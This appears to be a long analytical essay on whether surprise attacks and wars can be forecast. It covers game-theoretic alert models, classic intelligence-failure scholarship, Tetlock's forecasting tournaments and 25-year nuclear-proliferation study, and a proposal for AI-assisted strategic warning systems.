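Some news that sounds important wouldn't help. Suppose the outsider learns that the attacker now stands to gain 20 from a surprise attack instead of 5. The defender responds by being on alert 80% of the time, and the chance of a strike stays at 1/9, because that figure depends only on the defender's payoffs. This is Gartzke's argument in miniature. The two sides have already taken the new fact into account. (Cheaper alerts do change the forecast. If a false alarm cost the defender 0.5 instead of 1, the chance of a strike would fall to about 6%.)

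The game makes the strong assumptions that both sides know all the payoffs, choose once and at the same time, see none of each other's preparations, and reason flawlessly. Real armies take weeks to assemble, and satellites can detect this. Leaders also don't usually decide at random. The more natural interpretation is that the attacker's choice depends on private details, such as whether one brigade is ready or one minister can be persuaded, and so looks to outsiders like a random draw with one-in-nine odds.

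The 11% ceiling applies only to a defender who has just the public facts. Suppose the defender secretly obtains the attacker's orders each time. Its forecasts are then 100% or 0%, its Brier score is zero, and it goes on alert only when a strike is coming. Its average loss per crisis falls from 1.11 to 0.22. If the attacker discovers that the defender is reading its orders, it stops attacking and the loss falls to zero, although the source would then have no successful warnings on record.

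But there has to be a plan to steal, and months before an attack there may not be one yet.

### Why governments disbelieve good evidence

The literature on surprise attacks starts from the observation that victims often had the evidence and failed to act on it. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) is the classic account. Several American agencies each held part of the evidence in 1941. Some of it was lost among signs of a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Bureaucracy slowed some of it, and secrecy rules kept some from people who could have used it. Wohlstetter called the useful evidence signals and the rest noise. The book's foreword blames a "poverty of expectations", a habit of watching for familiar dangers instead of likely ones.

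Noise makes it hard to tell how much the signs of an attack should raise its probability. Start with the game's 11%, or odds of 1 to 8, and suppose some sign turns up twice as often before attacks as in crises that pass. Seeing it doubles the odds to 1 to 4, or 20%. Three such signs would make the odds even if they were independent. If all three are reports of the same naval exercise, they count once, and the right figure is still 20%. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* applies a formal model of this problem to Pearl Harbor, in which an analyst weighs signals that may or may not be independent and decides whether to raise the alarm or wait for more. A competent enemy makes the analyst's job harder by staging the same exercise every year, so that it becomes a weaker sign of attack.

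Richard Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that no reorganization could prevent intelligence failures. The evidence is ambiguous because there is too little or too much of it, so analysts hedge, and leaders can pick whichever part of an estimate suits their existing policy. Reforms adopted after a disaster erode because they take time and money and seem to achieve nothing in years without a crisis. Betts blamed leaders most, because they often dismiss correct estimates.

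*Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?* (Trujillo 2012) explains why Betts found that each of the usual remedies for intelligence failure creates a new problem. If analysts always assume the worst, every threat looks alike and people stop reacting. Competing teams give leaders a choice of conclusions. An official devil's advocate is easy to ignore because everyone knows that arguing is part of the job.

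Michael Handel, who wrote about Israel's surprise in the Yom Kippur War of 1973, reached similarly gloomy conclusions, which he framed as paradoxes. The best known is the risk paradox: "The greater the risk, the less likely it seems", and so the less risky it becomes. Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, builds a theory around it. In his account, surprise attracts the weaker side because it briefly leaves the stronger side unable to fight back, which puts otherwise impossible aims within reach. The stronger side assumes its army would be alert, concludes that such an attack would be madness, and discounts reports that one is coming. Wirtz thinks this describes Israel before the Hamas attack of October 2023.

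In terms of the game, the victim has considered the −5 an attacker gets against a defender on alert but forgotten the +5 it gets against one that is not on alert. A defender who reasons this way forecasts a 0% chance of attack and never goes on alert, so an attacker who understands the mistake can strike every time.

The stronger side can correctly judge that an enemy's plan would fail and still be wrong about whether the attack will come. Wirtz's lecture *Theory of Surprise* recounts that before the Tet offensive of 1968, most American analysts dismissed reports that the communists were planning to set off an uprising in South Vietnam, because they thought the southerners wouldn't rise. They were right about the southerners, but the communists launched the offensive anyway.

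### Failures can recur while accuracy improves

The members of this school are surely right that there will be more failures, but that doesn't mean forecasts can't get better. Suppose a government faces ten attacks over several decades and has a 50% chance of missing each one. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. If it cuts its chance of missing each attack to 20%, it still has an 89% chance of missing at least one. On average it would suffer two surprises instead of five, though some people would still take each one as evidence that nothing had changed.

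Betts allowed that "marginal reforms may reduce the probability of error", in a passage that Trujillo quotes. His 2007 book *Enemies of Intelligence* also argues that better procedures can improve analysis, but only at the margin, according to Dujmovic (2007), who reviewed it for the CIA's journal. Betts also warned against judging an estimate only by whether it came true. As The American Interest (2007) paraphrases him, the American estimate of Iraq's weapons in 2002 was "dead wrong" in its conclusions, yet the proper one to make from the evidence then available. Better collection might have corrected that estimate, but better analysis wouldn't have.

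His point about remedies is harder to answer. Assuming the worst catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, and analysts get no better at telling the two apart. In forecast-scoring terms, it moves the threshold for warning but does not change the AUC. But this applies only to remedies that change how readily analysts warn. A new source inside the rival's general staff raises the AUC, and so does a method that stops analysts from counting one naval exercise as three pieces of evidence.

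Leaders who won't listen can make a good forecast useless as a warning without making it less accurate, so this part of Betts's argument has little bearing on how accurate forecasters can be.

The literature on surprise also cannot show how often warning fails, because it mostly covers cases where surprise occurred. Wirtz remarks that after an attack, someone generally finds an eerily prophetic analysis in the files. The files from crises that ended without an attack probably contain some equally vivid predictions, but few people look for them. Gartzke makes a related criticism of case studies of war. Whatever conditions a researcher finds before wars will also have been present in crises that ended peacefully, so only a sample containing both kinds of crisis can show whether those conditions matter.

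Counting the years without war can make a forecaster who never warns look accurate. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year colleagues predicted war, and he told them they were mistaken. "I was only wrong twice," he said. The Brier score, which penalizes people only lightly for never warning of rare events, would rate him almost as well as someone who forecast the base rate of war every year.

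Handel's paradox may even help forecasters, because it describes an error that runs in one direction, and people can learn to correct for such errors. An analyst could ask what a reckless-looking plan would achieve if nobody were ready for it, and raise the probability accordingly. This would produce more false alarms, since many weak and angry groups have wild plans that they never carry out. Wirtz thinks the theory can explain who is likely to be a target and why surprise succeeds, though he concedes that it has not yet been put to practical use. Handel hoped mainly to reduce the harm that surprise does. Bar (2025), a former senior officer in Israeli intelligence, takes a similar view in *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown*. He writes that strategic surprise "cannot be fully avoided" and focuses on how to recover from it.

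### Whether better prediction would prevent wars

Fearon's argument implies that if hidden information helps cause wars, AI that made rivals easier to read might prevent some. Two governments that each think they have a 75% chance of winning can't agree on a split, but a forecasting system that both trusted would only have to lower each estimate to 65%. Reconnaissance satellites, an older technology, provide some evidence. Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke, in *Spying from Space* (2021), found that countries with these satellites were significantly less likely to get into high-casualty military disputes. But these countries also tend to be rich and well armed, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the satellites.

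The objection is that governments want good terms as well as peace, so they will try to defeat any system that can predict their decisions. Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori, in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008), modeled states that begin with no military secrets and found that even these states may choose to create some, for example by arming in ways that a rival can't predict. If a government knew that a rival's software had learned from the government's past behavior, it would have reason to behave differently and to give the software misleading evidence.

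Better information can also hurt the side that has it. If the defender in the attack-and-alert game has an AI system that detects 40% of strikes in preparation and never raises a false alarm, its average loss falls from 1.11 to 0.76, provided the attacker doesn't know about the system. If the attacker does know, the defender's average loss rises to 1.17, which is worse than having no system. The defender relaxes when the system raises no alarm, and goes on alert only one time in six. The attacker, who will be caught 40% of the time but otherwise usually finds the defender unready, strikes 17% of the time instead of 11%. The defender loses more even though its own forecasts are slightly more accurate, with an expected Brier score of 0.092 instead of 0.099. The attacker gives up only when the system catches more than half of all strikes.

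*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) contains another game of this kind, in which an AI that knows the true state of affairs can reveal it to the defender. The attacker anticipates this and changes its move, which leaves the defender worse off. The paper traces the idea to Thomas Schelling, who pointed out in 1960 that information can have negative value in a conflict. A source the rival doesn't know about can't backfire in this way, which is one reason intelligence agencies guard their methods.

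AI might also help a government understand its own stake in a conflict. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, model a confrontation in which each side decides how far to escalate before backing down, while the risk of a disaster that neither controls keeps growing. If the two sides start out alike, peace becomes more likely when each gets a better idea of how much winning would be worth to it, even though neither shares what it learns. This is mainly because only one side has to back down. If each side's stake is equally likely to be high or low, there is a 75% chance that at least one side's is low, and a government that discovers its stake is low concedes early. This effect outweighs the added stubbornness of governments that discover their stake is high.

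So private information can promote peace, provided it is about one's own interests. When only one side learns more about its own interests, a small improvement still helps if the rivals begin as equals. It can make disaster more likely if they begin as unequals, as may well be the case for governments with unequal access to AI. The model also leaves out learning about the rival, which is what warning agencies are for.

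*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which looks at how smaller wars could draw in the great powers, does not settle whether AI's net effect would be harmful. AI-generated disinformation could make it harder for governments to communicate in a crisis, but better early-warning tools could offset or even reverse the damage if they arrive in time.

Some wars would happen even with perfect information. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states can't always commit themselves to a bargain. A declining state may attack now because its rising rival can't credibly promise to stay moderate once it is stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this to a race for AI far more capable than people, and argues that commitment problems are a bigger danger there than private information. Gartzke expects such wars to be rare, because states would prefer most bargains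 to a fight that ends only when one side can't go on. Better prediction wouldn't remove the motive, since the declining state would attack because it accurately foresaw its rival's rise. But the shift in power behind such a war is often public, so the war could be easier to foresee than one that starts from a hidden miscalculation.

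## The case that some political outcomes can be forecast

Since the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock has asked people to put probabilities on political events and scored their answers afterward. He uses the name "meliorists" for people who think such forecasting can improve within limits. According to Tetlock and colleagues, meliorists accept that shocks will sometimes ruin the best forecasts and that experts are prone to fads and groupthink, but they think complex systems are less sensitive to small disturbances than skeptics believe. Meliorists argue that negative feedback keeps some systems stable for long stretches, and that the shocks that end those stretches are often partly predictable.

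Tetlock, Michael Horowitz and Richard Herrmann put this case to Jervis in the 2012 symposium. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, by two forecasters who are themselves doubtful about looking decades ahead, sums up the reply that interconnection still leaves pockets of predictability, and that understanding it can help enlarge them. In this view, researchers should concentrate on questions in a "Goldilocks zone" of difficulty, where the outcome seems between 10% and 90% likely beforehand.

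This is a sensible way to test forecasters, since questions with obvious answers, such as whether Norway will build a nuclear bomb, are a poor test of skill. It suits strategic warning less well, because a surprise attack often looks less than 10% likely until shortly before it happens. A good record in the Goldilocks zone doesn't prove that a forecaster can tell a 1% risk from a 5% one.

Ward points out in *Can We Predict Politics?* that pessimists have been wrong about other fields. John Stuart Mill had to argue against a general belief that the study of tides would never be precise. Lewis Fry Richardson spent more than two years calculating the weather for a single day in 1910, and in 1922 he imagined a hall of human calculators large enough to do the job properly. Ward wants security scholars to produce fewer theories and more predictions, partly because predictions would expose bad theories.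 Richardson, though, already had usable equations, which political scientists lack, and mainly needed a faster way to solve them.

### Causal regularity

Meliorists need a way to identify pockets of predictability in advance, or they could simply point to whatever people happened to forecast well. In *What is predictable?* (2024), the political scientist Daniel Treisman proposes that long-range forecasting depends on causal regularity, meaning how consistently the same causes produce the same outcome. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues endorse the idea in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* and use it to explain when experts will do better than other well-informed people. They expect experts to have an advantage when causal regularity is moderate, because everyone gets the answer right when it is very high and nobody does when it is very low.

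The spread of nuclear weapons is fairly regular in this sense. A country needs the technology and the money, and its leaders have to want a bomb badly enough to accept sanctions or worse. Border changes are less regular because they come about in many different ways.

Treisman also gives an example in which the long-range forecast is easier than the short-range one: the effect of economic development on whether a country becomes a democracy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of a group of dictatorships are rich, with a 5% chance of becoming democracies each year, and half are poor, with a 0.5% chance. A forecaster who knows only which countries are rich has an AUC of 0.71 for the coming year. Over 25 years the chances grow to 72% and 12%, and the same information gives an AUC of 0.81 because wealth has had longer to take effect.

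The forecaster still cannot tell in which year any of the countries will change. The example also assumes that the yearly risks stay the same for 25 years, which Jervis's argument gives reason to doubt.

### Experts, chimps and simple rules

Tetlock's interest in scoring forecasts grew partly out of the arguments over Mikhail Gorbachev. In Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls that nobody expected Gorbachev to bring in such radical reforms. Conservatives had thought the Soviet Union could be contained but wouldn't change. Afterwards they credited American pressure for the reforms, while liberals decided that the failing Soviet economy would have brought them about anyway.

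For the project that became *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock recruited about 280 people whose work involved forecasting, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. They included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. According to Ward, they made about 25,000 forecasts. Most concerned events one, three or five years ahead.

Specialists struggled to forecast more accurately than people from other fields. They also had trouble beating a simple rule that projected past base rates forward, particularly on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Accuracy fell as the forecasts reached further ahead.

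Journalists and politicians often shorten this to the claim that experts predict no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Tetlock and colleagues reject that reading, and Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, summarizes the results better by saying that the experts were bad, other people were worse, and simple algorithms beat both. Tetlock is partly responsible for the comparison, though. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) told an audience that on questions five years out it is "very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than the dart-throwing chimpanzee". The fairest summary is probably that experts beat chance, but by less as the horizon approached five years, and that they seldom beat a good simple rule.

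Doing worse than a simple rule differs from doing worse than chance, because a rule that forecasts an outcome better than experts do shows that the outcome has a pattern they missed. Some of their error therefore comes from lack of skill, which is evidence against the view that politics is unpredictable. This is less encouraging for warning, because a rule that projects the past forward does well mainly when things continue as they are, so a government could seldom use it to foresee a rival doing something new.

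Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. Collins reports in *Expert Political judgment* that foxes had better calibration and better discrimination (which resolution measures). When events surprised them, foxes moved their beliefs about 59% as far as probability theory required, and hedgehogs only 19%. If the evidence should have taken a forecaster from 20% to 60%, a typical fox would have stopped at about 44% and a typical hedgehog at about 28%. In some exercises the hedgehogs moved the wrong way.

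Long experience of a subject can make this worse. John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, told Tetlock that analysts new to East Germany were the quickest to see that the country was falling apart, and the veterans were the slowest. Tetlock compares the veterans to subjects in a psychology experiment who watch a blurred picture slowly come into focus. Subjects who start with the blurriest version settle on a wrong guess, so they take longer to recognize the picture than those who join halfway through.

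### What the tournaments added

In the 2010s the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran forecasting tournaments to find out how much accuracy could improve. Tetlock's team won by wide margins. It looked for talented forecasters, trained them, put them in teams and combined their answers statistically. It also selected people who repeatedly finished near the top, and they became known as superforecasters.

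Tetlock and colleagues estimate that a training module of about an hour improved accuracy by 8 to 12%, and that selecting superforecasters improved it by 25 to 40%. If these figures are reductions in the Brier score, training would lower a group's score from 0.20 to about 0.18, and superforecasters answering the same questions would score between 0.12 and 0.15. The volunteers worked mostly from public information, so the difference can't be due to secrets. At least that much of the ordinary forecasters' error came from a lack of skill or effort.

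The tournaments also suggested that more skilled forecasters can see further ahead. Superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days before an outcome as regular forecasters were at 80 days. This may be the most useful result in the literature for strategic warning, because a year's notice gives a government time to move forces, build stocks or change its policy. But it only compares the two groups, and doesn't show that either group's forecasts were accurate enough to act on. Tetlock also acknowledged that IARPA's questions didn't extend much beyond 400 days.

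Many of the questions were also unlike those that warning analysts face. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes a later IARPA competition in which 1,085 people worked on 398 questions over eight months, some of them with help from statistical models. About 45% of the questions concerned regularly published figures. One, opened on September 4, 2019, asked for the price of gasoline in Nairobi that November. Nobody was trying to hide that price, as a government might hide plans for a surprise attack. The combined system of people and models was more accurate than people alone, but the models that the team built for other kinds of questions, such as elections and the resignations of leaders, either covered very few of them or performed poorly.

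### Forecasts inside intelligence agencies

Unlike volunteer forecasters, professional analysts can see secret information and write for officials who may act on it. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts taken from Canadian intelligence reports. Calibration and discrimination were very good, and senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. When the analysts' probabilities were off, it was mainly because they were too cautious, saying "probably" about things that nearly always happened.

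This is evidence against the idea that intelligence analysis is mostly guesswork. But analysts and their clients choose what the reports cover, and a report can contain many forecasts that any attentive reader of the news would get right. Without a group of outsiders answering the same questions, it is impossible to tell how much the analysts' skill or access to secret information contributed to their accuracy. Analysts can also have a high average score and still miss the event that mattered most.

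Agencies rarely check longer-range work in this way. In *Assessing Futures Intelligence*, Wirtz and George review *Global Trends 2025*, a public report by the National Intelligence Council, and complain that scholars and practitioners have spent little time finding out what makes such estimates right or wrong. Tetlock's examples of older long-range work are not reassuring. In the 1960s, experts gathered by the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, expected permanent bases on the Moon and a Maoist invasion of Southeast Asia, but missed the rise of China and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

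### A test over 25 years

The best evidence on forecasting decades ahead comes from a side project Tetlock ran while researching *Expert Political Judgment*. In 1988 he asked 13 forecasters how likely each of 21 candidates was to become a declared nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test explosion, in the next 5, 10 and 25 years. One of the candidates was "any sub-national actor/terrorist group". In 1997 he gave a similar list to 34 forecasters and added 40 questions about whether particular borders would change or regions secede. The last forecasts could be checked in 2022.

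He gave the forecasters little time, and most finished the nuclear questions in about an hour, or roughly three minutes per country and one minute per probability. Based on how they described their own work, four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as experts on proliferation, and nine of the 34 counted as experts on borders and secession. The rest were highly educated generalists.

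Three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change, including those on Sudan, Kosovo and Russia's border with Ukraine. Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters' Brier scores with those from two simple rules, always predicting no change and always predicting the base rate.

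| Subject and horizon | Base rate | Always "no change" | Always the base rate | Generalists | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders and secession, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders and secession, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
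| Borders and secession, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate rule has an unfair advantage here because it uses the actual frequency of changes, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. The proliferation experts still beat it easily at 10 and 25 years. At five years they only tied with it and with the rule that nothing would change, which are hard to beat when almost nothing happens.

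Both groups were well calibrated, but the experts had better resolution. On the nuclear questions, the experts' AUC was 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders and secession, AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75 and expertise gave no advantage. Even 0.75 is well above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

The proliferation experts were better than the generalists at distinguishing countries that would test a weapon from those that wouldn't. Over 25 years, they gave the three countries that did test one average probabilities of 71 to 75%, while the generalists gave them 51 to 54%. The experts gave lower probabilities than the generalists to Saudi Arabia (6% against 14%) and Iraq (37% against 49%), which did not test one. Forecasts above 50% were wrong 23% of the time when they came from experts and 45% of the time when they came from generalists.

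Etel Solingen, who studies why states do or don't seek the bomb, has suggested a reason. Generalists may have reasoned, like many scholars of the time, that states in a dangerous world have to look after themselves, and that any country with hostile neighbors and enough money would therefore eventually want a bomb. If that were true, there would probably have been far more than nine nuclear states in 2023. The experts also knew about the domestic politics and foreign pressure that hold countries back. The forecasts fit this explanation fairly well, except that the experts gave Iran a slightly higher probability than the generalists did.

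Forecasters in both groups did passably at working out how risk accumulates over time. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance over five years, and expects the risk to hold steady, should give it 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Most forecasters' estimates rose more slowly than that, and the proliferation experts came closest. Averaging the forecasts also helped, most of all at 25 years.

### How much the 25-year study can bear

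The AUC figures look more solid than they are. Only one of the nuclear events, Pakistan's test, fell within five years of a forecast. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that a government acting whenever an expert gave at least a 30% chance would have caught 82% of cases of proliferation within five years, with false alarms on only 4% of the rest. But the 82% means only that nine of the 11 experts who made forecasts about Pakistan in 1997 gave at least a 30% chance. The false alarms come to about 11 forecasts out of 281. The slight fall in the experts' AUC, from 0.98 to 0.97, can't establish how fast foresight declines over longer periods, because it compares one event in one country with events in three.

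Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The scale went up in steps of 10%, and they told forecasters to round anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of the judgments were zero. Anyone concerned with warning would want to know whether a forecaster thought a danger was 1% or 4% likely, but these were both recorded as zero.

The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects on purpose, to give forecasters a chance. They concede most of the fair criticism that they asked easy questions in a calm period of history. But some cases were harder, and the experts kept their edge when the researchers looked only at those, which included the three countries that tested a weapon plus Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya.

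Luck is a more serious worry, because the forecasts could be scored against only one course of history. The experts thought it slightly more likely than not that Iran would acquire nuclear weapons within 25 years, and by 2022 it hadn't. If it had, their edge over the generalists would have grown a little, from 0.40 standard deviations to 0.43. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then followed Iran, the edge would have shrunk to 0.36. Tetlock and colleagues expect it would have disappeared quickly if more countries had done the same.

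The forecasts of nuclear war show the problem more clearly. In 1997, the proliferation experts gave a 5% chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years, and the generalists gave 13%. None was used, so the experts scored better. If one had been, the generalists would have done better, with an average Brier score of 0.73 against the experts' 0.85. Nobody can tell from the record which group was closer to the true risk. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such questions because it penalizes forecasters much more heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens.

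The same people also gave forecasts for 50 and 100 years ahead, and on these the experts and generalists hardly differed. Both put the chance of nuclear use by 2097 at about 40%, which researchers can't score for another seven decades. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* reasonably argues, about a later tournament in which 169 people estimated the risks facing humanity over a century, that such forecasts are closer to opinion polls. The 25-year forecasts are different because researchers can already check them against what happened.

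So the study establishes less than one might infer from its AUCs, but it does refute the claim, made by some skeptics, that geopolitical forecasting decades ahead is impossible. A handful of specialists, spending about three minutes on each country, separated the likely from the unlikely nuclear powers better than chance or the base rate would have. A skeptic can still call this an isolated exception, but meliorists claimed little more than that such exceptions exist.

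### Forecasts that depend on what a government does

Paul Poast, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, thinks the study asked for the wrong kind of forecast. He argues in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that a good theory usually implies that something will happen under some conditions and not others, rather than a plain yes or no. If officials were told that Iran had a 30% chance of going nuclear next year, they would also want to know how much that chance would change if they eased sanctions or threatened to attack.

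Tetlock and colleagues give an example of how two forecasters can agree on a probability but expect very different futures. Suppose that in 1997 one forecaster thought North Korea's government had a 20% chance of surviving for ten years, and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it did. Another thought it had a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of getting the bomb if it did. Both would put the chance of a nuclear North Korea at 18%, but the first would advise a government to prepare for a collapse, and the second to prepare for a long-lasting hostile state.

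Poast's own example is less convincing. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to the instability of its past. Most people count this as a failure, since the big powers of Western and Central Europe have stayed at peace with each other. Poast replies that Mearsheimer was assuming NATO would dissolve, and that since it expanded instead, the forecast was "actually quite accurate". But if the condition was never met, the forecast was never tested, and a theorist who can always point to an unmet condition can't be shown to be wrong.

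Conditional forecasts are useful if the forecaster states the condition beforehand and the condition is met often enough to measure the forecaster's accuracy. That will seldom happen for the choices that matter most to governments. A government either issues an ultimatum or doesn't, and nobody sees what would have followed from the other choice. *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024) suggests a partial solution. We may learn little from forecasting records about whether a theory of international relations is true, but they are a fair guide to how far to trust its supporters when they predict the results of a policy.

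### Status, trends and the decisions of great powers

Most of the successful forecasts in this record were about status or slow trends, such as which countries would have nuclear weapons. Experts failed mostly on changes of leader and policy, where they could hardly beat the base rate. Gorbachev's reforms, a decision by the leader of a great power, surprised the experts.

In the 25-year study, the questions about great powers were mostly about borders, such as Russia's with Ukraine and the Baltic states or China's with India. These belong to the group of questions on which expertise didn't help, and the forecasts in that group were also too low on average. Border experts had given the changes that did occur within five years an average probability of 28%, and generalists had given them 37%.

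Forecasters also look better when judged over a long window than they would to a government that needs a date. Someone who said in 1997 that Russia's border with Ukraine would probably change within 25 years would have got full credit whether Russia seized Crimea in 2014, as it did, or in 2004. An attack with a 2% chance each year has about a 40% chance of happening within 25 years. That is ample reason to build fortifications or find allies, but it doesn't tell a government when to call up its reserves.

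How well an event's timing can be forecast also depends on what sets the date. One of the experts in 1997 wrote that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away". North Korea tested its first weapon nine years later. It still had engineering to do, and someone who understood the engineering could estimate how long that would take. India had set off a nuclear device in 1974 and could have tested again in almost any year after that, so the timing depended on when its leaders chose to. When a great power already has the missiles, ships and troops for an attack, the timing usually depends on its leaders' choice too.

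## The case for AI-assisted strategic warning and the objections to it

Most people who want AI for strategic warning don't claim that it will predict the day a leader chooses to attack. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy make a more modest case in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (2025), which they wrote for two research bodies, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in the United States and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, after interviewing officials, academics and companies in both countries.

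They concluded that no AI system of the time could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. But they did their interviews between September and December 2024, so their conclusion is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Their reasons for wanting help are less dated because they concern human analysts, who are short of time, become attached to their own picture of a country, and sometimes leave out evidence because they don't know it exists.

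### Tinder, kindling and the path of the fire

The paper identifies two uses of AI as the most promising. One is to track the indicators of conflict risk more accurately, with more data and more kinds of data than any staff could read. The other is to work out the possible outcomes of a shock, such as a coup, immediately after it happens, which would help most in places that intelligence services usually neglect. The paper compares these uses to watching the tinder and predicting the path of a forest fire, without knowing when someone will strike the match.

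July 1914 shows how the second use might help. If a system had mapped the possible results of the archduke's murder the morning after it happened, the British government would have had that map about five weeks before Britain entered the war. Software could easily list the outcomes, but it would be hard to pick the few that deserve a minister's attention. If five governments each have three options, one round of decisions can go 243 ways, and two rounds can go 59,049 ways.

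For predictions made before any shock, the authors found that existing models made less specific predictions the further ahead they forecast. Models that score a country's risk of instability forecast a year or two ahead. Models that forecast the uncertain result of an expected event, such as an election, work over weeks or months. Models that predict where something will happen, such as where troops will go next, usually cover a week or less. Only the instability scores give the lead time that strategic warning needs, and a score for a whole country doesn't predict what its government will do. Such scores can also be obvious, and the authors admit that most policymakers wouldn't need a model to know that Denmark will be more stable than Niger.

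### How an indicator becomes a probability

A warning system of this kind starts with raw data, such as satellite images, phone signals and news in many languages. Software turns the data into indicators, such as more tents than usual beside a military hospital. A statistical model then compares the indicators with past crises to produce a probability. The analyst receives that probability as one piece of evidence among others.

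An invented example shows where AI could improve this chain. Suppose 10% of crises of a certain kind end in an attack, and armies set up field hospitals near the border before 60% of attacks but in only 10% of the crises that end without one. Someone who knew for certain that the hospitals were there should put the chance of attack at 40%.

Analysts working from photographs can't be certain that a hospital is there. If an overworked team spots real hospitals half the time, and reports hospitals that aren't there 10% of the time, it will report hospitals before 34% of attacks and in 14% of other crises. After a report, analysts would then be justified in forecasting only a 21% chance of attack. Software that checks every image might catch 90% of real hospitals and make false reports only 2% of the time, which would raise the forecast after a report to 36%. That is a large gain, but even perfect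 reading of photographs couldn't raise the forecast above 40%, because some armies put up hospitals and never attack.

### Two obstacles

The example assumes we know how often field hospitals appear before attacks. Balakrishnan and colleagues list scarce and inconsistent data of this kind as the first of two main obstacles. Most catalogs of conflicts contain a few dozen cases, or hundreds at best, and their compilers didn't record the same things about each case. If 12 of 20 past attackers set up field hospitals, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%, which would put the right forecast anywhere from 31% to 47%. Adding indicators makes the problem worse. Ten yes-or-no indicators can combine in 1,024 ways, so a model can fit a few dozen past cases perfectly and still be almost useless for predicting the next one.

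The paper's ideal dataset would cover tens of thousands of events. There haven't been nearly that many wars between states, so most would have to be riots, coups and local clashes, which may reveal little about how a great power decides to invade. The paper also acknowledges that a cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms, which meteorologists know a great deal about, while rare political events have less in common with ordinary ones.

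The other obstacle is modeling individuals, who may act on impulse or hide their intentions. The authors mention the fruit seller whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring, and whom no agency would have thought to watch. Some of their interviewees doubted that AI would ever predict conflicts years ahead, or the moment when one breaks out. The authors are a little more hopeful about leaders, and suggest that "digital twins", simulated copies of a person, could come very close to predicting what they will do. That seems optimistic for the period that matters most in strategic warning, before a leader has made a decision. Even a perfect copy could then show only how often the leader would choose each option.

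### The three-phase plan

The authors propose that Britain and the United States build a warning system together in three phases.

| Phase | What the agencies would build | Staff | Start-up cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consistent data on past and present conflicts, including leaders' beliefs and biases | 40–300 | Under $10 million | $10–60 million |
| 2 | Many separate models, whose results analysts compare | 1,200–1,300 | $220–560 million | $240–460 million |
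| 3 | One simulation of all the known factors that cause or prevent conflict | 400–600 | $520–1,060 million | $80–120 million |

These figures come from official estimates for new military space organizations. They cover people and buildings but not the largest AI computing clusters. By the paper's estimate, those clusters might cost $100 billion by 2027 and still fall short of what the simulation would need.

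In the second phase, companies would build models of whole regions from public data, while governments would build smaller ones from secret data on particular groups and top-secret data on individuals. An analyst with the right clearances would compare the results, so nobody would have to merge everything into a single database. One academic said these models wouldn't have to be accurate, just thought-provoking. That may be fine for a list of scenarios, but a wrong probability could do real damage, even if it is thought-provoking.

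Officials also suggested testing the models by asking whether they could have predicted Pearl Harbor, 9/11 or the Arab Spring from what analysts knew beforehand. But a language model's training data already includes the outcomes, a problem researchers call leakage. A model that always predicted disaster would also pass all three tests. The paper's later suggestion to include conflicts that never broke out is better.

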